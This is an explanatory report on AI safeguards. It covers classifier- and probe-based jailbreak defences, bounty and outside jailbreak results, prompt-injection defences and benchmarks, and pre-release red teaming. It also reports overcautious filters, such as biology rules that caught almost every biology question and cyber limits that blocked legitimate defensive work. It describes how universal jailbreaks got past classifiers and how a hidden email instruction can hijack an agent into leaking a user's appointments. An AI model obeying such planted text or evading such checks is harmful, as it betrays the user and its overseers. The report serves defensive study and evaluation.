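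This first stage can still miss attacks, as Bayoumi and colleagues' risk gate did, but it keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer, so it may catch an attack it missed at first.

### Probes on the model's activations

With 77% of the cost in the first stage, the next saving had to come from there. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses calculations that the guarded model has already made. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

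z = w · a + b
p(harmful) = σ(z)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ again converts a score to a probability. Training changes only w and b, not the guarded model. Running the probe takes very little computation by the standards of language models. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

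A simple probe is jumpy, and one odd token can produce a very high score. The team therefore trained it on the average score of the last 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −2. Alone, the 10 would mean near-certain harm, but the average is −1.25, which corresponds to about a 22% probability of harm. When running, the system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

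The other difficulty lies in the labels, which apply to a whole exchange although the probe has to judge it token by token. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would count the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push the probe towards 50% for text that is plainly innocent. The team weighted the loss towards the tokens with the highest scores:

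loss = Σ k(t) × L(t), where k(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

L(t) is the usual classification loss at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions s. The setting τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. With τ at 1, as in the experiments, three positions with average scores of −2, 0 and 3 would get less than 1%, about 5% and about 95% of the weight. The probe can then score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. It is penalized heavily if it confidently flags any part of a harmless exchange, which suits a system where a single flag can cut off the answer.

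On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work the team had not used in training, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. That was better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as good as the large one, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe also worked well in combination with the large classifier, because their errors overlapped less than those of the small and large classifiers. The team chose how much weight to give each using the same test data, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

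In the final system the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the large classifier. The decision on those rests on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The next-generation system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the original exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's January 2026 summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

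### Refusals per ten million exchanges

Small percentages are easier to judge as numbers of blocked exchanges.

| System | Refusal rate | Blocked per ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | 4,400,000 |
| 2025 improved version, all CBRN weapons | 1.74% | 174,000 |
| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% (increase) | 38,000 |
| First-generation design, rebuilt for the 2026 comparison | 0.073% | 7,300 |
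| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the total share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the final system flagged in December 2025 during a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions just before it, so its main advantage over them is lower cost.

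The average block rate across all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on questions about chemistry. If, hypothetically, 1% of exchanges were about chemistry or biology and all the blocks fell on them, an overall block rate of 0.05% would mean that one in 20 of those exchanges was blocked.

### Serious vulnerabilities

For the 2026 trials, Cunningham and colleagues gave attackers eight questions and used the same kind of rubric. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Because some systems faced many more attempts than others, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

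| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals, which are not from the paper, treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. They all overlap. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the old design, which Anthropic describes in its summary as a cut of more than half in successful jailbreaks. But if the two designs were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The same calculation against the old design gives about 11% for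 the cascade and 15% for the final system.

Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger, though still moderate, evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 4.5% of the time, or 9% counting equally large differences in the other direction. There were too few vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems. One more in the final system would have doubled its rate to 0.010 per thousand queries, slightly above the other two.

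Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one skilled attacker who finds a weakness may go on to report several variants of it.

Attackers also found fewer fully universal jailbreaks in the newer systems. Against the old design, four attacks got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Bounty participants found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

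### Changes between the trials

The trials also tested the classifiers on different models. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the classifiers provided most of the protection in the earlier work. But a model that refuses more on its own could lower the count, and one that copes better with garbled instructions could raise it.

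From the cascade onwards, Anthropic also changed the rules. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave attackers the old questions and rubrics to practise on. Those changes should have helped the attackers. But it also paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting jailbreaks that worked on six or seven, which would have counted as high-risk.

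A more serious qualification, given in a footnote, is that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which the bounty's own attackers had not. The experts put in substantial effort and used automated tools.

All these trials concern weapons of mass destruction, where an attacker needs a long series of detailed technical answers, so a jailbreak that works half the time is of limited use. The same classifiers might do much worse at preventing fraud, where an attacker may need only one convincing letter, but the trials did not measure this.

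### Outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested several versions of the classifiers for Anthropic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of UK AISI's red team says that the team found a number of attacks and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, announced in February 2026, reports a stronger result, an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers and for the prompt filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. Against Anthropic's system, average scores on a set of biological misuse questions rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with simple additional prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

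The attack took about 660,000 queries, nearly as many as all the human attackers sent to the first-generation design, and cost about $330. UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary account with so many blocked requests would probably have lost access long before the attack finished. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. UK AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop such attacks, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

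*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) found that a jailbreak can get past the classifier and leave the model almost as capable as before. It applied a range of jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then ran the exchanges through the latest deployed classifier. With UK AISI's method, 92% to 100% of the exchanges passed, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. No other jailbreak achieved both a high pass rate and such a small loss on all three models. The loss with UK AISI's method was far smaller than the drop from 74% to 32% that Cunningham and colleagues had measured with cruder attacks, though the sample was small and the test did not include account monitoring.

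In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers since it deployed them in May 2025. It had earlier predicted that highly effective ones would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic learned of others privately, through the bounty and outside testers, and fixed all but the most recent, though this took longer than it had hoped. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz concluded that UK AISI, one of these private sources, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubted that even UK AISI came near the limit of what attackers could manage.

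### Later rules and unfiltered traffic

Anthropic has kept the method for later models and extended it to other subjects, including in the cybersecurity classifier for Claude Fable 5. It released Fable 5 with biology rules so broad that they caught almost every biology question. The system passed these questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company rewrote the rules with advice from specialists, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists cannot yet rely on Fable 5. The announcement does not include a vulnerability rate for the new version. Not every model that uses the method has the earlier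 system's low refusal rates, because the rate depends on how much harmless material a company is willing to block.

A software bug can have the same effect as a jailbreak. In the 2025 bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure among the requirements for security.

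The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap at the time, which Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted someone. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of all these conversations, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful were potentially dual use. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, but it admits that other, similar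 failures now seem more likely.

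## Tests of defences against instructions hidden in web pages and files

The attackers in Anthropic's trials wanted answers that the model was supposed to withhold, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker using this method needs no access to the user's conversation, only somewhere to put text that the model will read. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or running code.

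Suppose Priya has an agent that can read and send her email. She asks it to find a restaurant's booking confirmation and tell Sam what time dinner is. The confirmation contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to send Priya's appointments for the week to another address. Priya can't see the instruction, but the agent receives it with the rest of the email. If the agent obeys, Priya sees a correct message to Sam and may never notice that the agent also sent her appointments to the other address.

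The agent can make this mistake because software gives the model its instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. *AutoPI* (2026) describes three parts of this input: a system prompt, a user message, and data, which includes web pages, files and tool results. The model should follow the system prompt and the user, and treat the data only as information.

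David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it completely with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies because they hold the user's powers and an outsider can get them to use those powers.

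### Simulated inboxes and bank accounts

Researchers test defences in simulated environments, where a successful attack harms nobody. The best known is *AgentDojo* (2024), which gives an agent tools for simulated email, banking, travel booking and team chat. Each test pairs a user task, such as summarising unread messages, with an injection task, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo places the attacker's text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or moving money, so no model has to judge the result.

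The two main scores are task success, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and attack success, the share of injection tasks that it carries out. As with refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, neither score means much without the other. Priya's agent would count towards both scores, since Sam learned the time of dinner and the stranger got the appointments. AgentDojo also gives agents the injection tasks as ordinary requests, to check whether a low attack success rate only reflects an inability to do the tasks.

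AgentDojo's original attacks were fairly simple, and its tasks involve only text. A 2026 successor, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties. Real web pages may tell visitors to fill in one form before another, and an agent that ignores every instruction in its data will fail at tasks that depend on such instructions.

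### Training a model to rank instructions by source

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority and gives text in a web page or file no authority of its own. Developers teach models this ranking by giving them tasks that contain planted instructions and rewarding them for finishing the user's task while ignoring those instructions. SecurityBrief UK reported that Google DeepMind did this for Gemini in 2025 by fine-tuning it on a large set of automatically generated attacks.

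OpenAI trains its models against an attacking model called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. Unlike a fixed dataset, an automated attacker can also supply new examples as the defending model improves.

OpenAI reports separate results for direct injection, which comes from the user, and indirect injection, which comes from third-party content. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports failure rates of 0.01% and 0.21%.

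The success rate of indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18 between the two models. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. On an outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a much smaller improvement. Training against one attacker seems to help against others, but less than the in-house figures suggest.

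### Marking untrusted text

A deployer that cannot retrain the model can still show it which text is untrusted. The simplest way is to enclose the text in tags. One version of Microsoft's spotlighting inserts a special character between the words of a document, so that every part of it looks different from the user's request. In Microsoft's own experiments in 2024, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

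These methods need few resources, but they work only if the model responds to the cues they give it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, with attacks that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. *AutoPI* notes that most published rates still come from fixed sets of attack text. David C recommends marking text to make attacks harder, but warns against relying on it to stop them.

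### Detecting planted instructions

Detection classifiers resemble the prompt and output filters described earlier, but they check what the agent reads and does. Anthropic runs probes that inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, a second classifier blocks dangerous actions the agent proposes. In Priya's case, the probe might catch the hidden line, and the second classifier might catch the message to an unknown address.

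Blocking an email also inconveniences the user. If Google's Gemini finds malicious content while summarising Gmail messages, it may omit the offending message or refuse to produce a summary. An attacker who cannot hijack the agent may therefore still be able to stop it from working.

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to measure the effect of its probes. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models reasoning before they answered.

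| Model | Original Shade, no probes | Original Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Probes reduced the attack success rate in every row, sometimes by a factor of five or more. But the stronger version of Shade still succeeded at least once in 35 to 40 of the 40 scenarios, depending on the model. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well.

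The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the older Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's filter against cyberattacks passes suspicious requests to that model. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the original test and about 64% in the stronger one. All the successful attacks in the stronger test went through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison between the models is not entirely fair, because the filter decides which requests each one receives, and Gray Swan had trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models. Still, the filter, which is meant to stop malicious users, seems to have left honest users more exposed to injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

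### CaMeL: planning before reading

Training, marking and detection are all meant to stop the model from obeying planted text. Another approach limits what the model can do if it does obey. For example, before the agent reads anything, tool filtering removes every tool that the task does not need. This would not help Priya, because her task requires the agent to send email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. It would handle Priya's request like this:

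1. A planning model sees her request but none of her email. It writes a short Python program that finds the confirmation, extracts the time and sends it to Sam.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the confirmation and returns the time of dinner.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Sam's address came from Priya and the time came from the restaurant's email.
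4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these origins against a security policy.

The hidden line cannot add a second message, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the harder case, in which planted text changes a value that the program uses, such as a recipient's address. The interpreter would label the address as coming from untrusted text, and the policy could forbid sending private data there. But CaMeL does not guarantee that the value is correct, so the second model might still return the wrong time for Sam's dinner.

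CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was substantially more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or tool filtering. Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at writing programs, but better programming can't solve every case. If Priya asks her agent to follow the instructions in her manager's latest email, the planning model can't write the full program without knowing what they are. CaMeL would probably lose more tasks on AgentDyn, where plans have to change along the way and some outside instructions are worth following. The protection also depends on someone writing a policy that prevents leaks of private data without blocking legitimate messages.

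### Attack rates in 2026

Gray Swan's benchmark grew out of public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability, which fits the low attack success rates for Sonnet 5 in the Shade tests.

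Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks from these competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. They cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
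| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Anthropic published the Claude and Gemini figures, and OpenAI published its own two days later, in September 2026. Gray Swan ran the tests for both companies, under slightly different conditions. The Claude models ran with their usual misuse filters but without injection probes, while Astra ran with safeguards on. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is probably too large for these differences to explain.

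The scores also change with the benchmark. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its attack success rate over 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the rate was 4.8%, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and its filters now sent some requests to an older model.

Browser agents did best. Anthropic tested them in 110 environments, allowing ten attempts in each, with attacks that people had developed against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and these successes occurred in ten of the environments. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded. If the environments were a random sample of real ones, this result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of real environments. The attackers also had no chance to adapt to Fable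 5.1 or to auto mode.

Comparisons across developers have only recently become possible. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

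### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 87% in 200.

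Measured rates for several Claude models show that attempts are not independent in practice, because the failure of one is quite informative about the next. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
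|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The formula works fairly well for a few attempts but badly for many, mainly because p is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. If attacks can never succeed in half the scenarios, and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in the others, the average is 5%. The formula then predicts a 99% chance of success over 100 attempts, but the true figure is 50% because more attempts don't help in the impossible half.

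The formula can also give too low a result, because p rises if the attacker learns from failures. Opus 5's rate in the coding scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained a better attacker. A low rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attacker as to the model's resistance.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If n agents read the email and each has a probability p of being hijacked, the expected number hijacked is n × p, even if the outcomes aren't independent. At a rate of 0.1%, an email that 100,000 agents read would hijack 100 of them on average. Many attempts on a single system are easier to notice. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

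### Better training or limited powers

The falling rates have led some people to think that training, with help from classifiers, will make the problem manageable. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time, and it is still scaling up training against GPT-Red. After no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder even suggested that the model may have solved the problem for browsers.

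David C expects no complete solution. In his view, training, marking and detection all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He advises companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software rules that do not rely on a language model. One rule, which he takes from an online discussion, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, Priya's agent would lose access to her calendar after reading the restaurant's email, and could no longer send messages on her behalf without her approval. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He fears a repeat of the decade of breaches that followed the spread of SQL databases on the web.

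The two camps partly agree. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Google DeepMind said earlier that year that robustness would need defences at every layer (The Hacker News, 2025). Google already combines training with classifiers and system-level safeguards. The camps still disagree about how much power to give an agent whose measured attack success rate is low but not zero.

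The evidence favours the NCSC's advice where a mistake would do serious harm. Training has made attacks much rarer, but its measured benefit depends on who is attacking, as the two versions of Shade show. A rule that stops an agent from emailing strangers works equally well however skilled the attacker is, provided the software enforces it correctly. For low-stakes work that the user can undo, such as drafting replies for Priya to check, the extra security may not be worth the lost tasks.

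The programmer Willison (2026), who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote in June that he thought training had made attacks much harder, after some 6,000 attempts on one system had failed. If those attempts were independent and typical, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But he saw no guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and still advised against deploying agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

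## Red teaming and safety evaluations before release

Many of the figures in the earlier sections come from tests that developers ran before releasing a model. Capability tests measure whether the model can do something dangerous, compliance tests measure whether it does so when someone simply asks, and robustness tests measure whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. The results are easy to confuse, but a model that refuses every plain request for instructions on growing a virus may still be able to give them, and may do so when jailbroken.

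### Capability, compliance and robustness

Capability tests can underestimate a model that refuses to answer some of the questions. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but it had declined many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%, which OpenAI uses as an upper bound. For the most dangerous abilities, OpenAI tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no refusal training.

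Uplift studies measure whether people get further with a model than without it, which a high score on written questions does not show. One group gets the model and another gets only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one such study, in which people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus but did not have to carry it out. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

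In a compliance test, the developer gives the finished model plain requests, usually with the filters off. Astra's safety score on severe biological requests was 99.8%, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused slightly more harmless biology questions, about 2% compared with 1%.

Robustness tests add an attacker. They may measure the share of attacks that fail, or the time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker holds a conversation with the model, adjusts to each reply and can start again. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

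Capability tests determine how strong the safeguards have to be, and the other two kinds of test help determine whether they are strong enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it. Anthropic's equivalent policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or once Anthropic can't rule this out. If a company underestimates a model's capabilities, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

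### What each method finds best

Domain experts are best at judging whether an answer would work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reported that one answer from Astra's helpful-only version got full marks on both criteria of an automated test, but SecureBio's expert reviewers questioned the plan's efficiency and reliability. Experts are scarce, so they can review only a small share of a model's answers.

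Bounties attract attackers the company would not have thought to hire, and are good for finding unexpected methods. They work only while the company pays more than other buyers would. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid outside firms to monitor black markets for higher offers.

Model-generated attacks are most useful for testing that needs many attempts, such as repeating old jailbreaks against a new model, trying thousands of variations and searching for new jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor to look for universal jailbreaks. It reports 200,000 hours for Astra, but that figure covers only part of the work.

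Automated attacks can also be used to compare companies. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one that worked across every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Because the attacks were built from known components, the test mainly shows which developers have fixed known weaknesses. Skilled people had already found other ways to jailbreak GPT-5.6.

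Standard benchmarks are best for comparing how models handle ordinary harmful requests. AILuminate, from MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden, so that developers can't train on them. A group of judge models marks each answer as acceptable or not under the benchmark's own rules. The grade depends on how the model compares with a reference built from open-weight models:

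| Grade | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

A "good" model is thus about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular product. The prompts are also single requests without jailbreaks. When MLCommons added common jailbreaks in a trial version in October 2025, the safety scores of 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

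Government testers can bring knowledge of national security threats and compare the safeguards of rival companies, which seldom see each other's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023. In 2025, OpenAI credited its American counterpart, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. AISI and CAISI have jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and AISI reports that the model trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so a company can decide what they test and for how long.

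### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time it had rated a model Critical, and released Astra two days later.

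Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but part of that score may come from memory. In one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

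OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

The outside evidence is more mixed. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own trials against products it has not named. If the rating is wrong, the error leads to stricter safeguards, not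 weaker ones.

OpenAI then measured how often the model alone, without filters, refused prohibited requests written as jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's attacking programs aimed these prompts at earlier models, so Astra's own figures are more informative than the gap between the columns. Its refusal rate is lowest in cybersecurity, the area where OpenAI considers it most dangerous. About one attack in 12 got past the model there, and filters and account checks have to stop those.

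OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, with the vetted-access programme Daybreak Blue to follow. The restriction hinders defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will repair it. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required such a proof under the ordinary safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work.

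The refusal rates don't verify the strength of the whole system, because OpenAI ran the test with every safeguard switched off except the model's training. OpenAI also wrote the policy and assembled the prompts. When it attacked the complete system, it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and it added countermeasures. Four private firms also attacked the system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. They had an advantage over real attackers, because OpenAI showed them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI doesn't name the firms or say how many hours they worked, so it's hard to tell how strong this evidence is.

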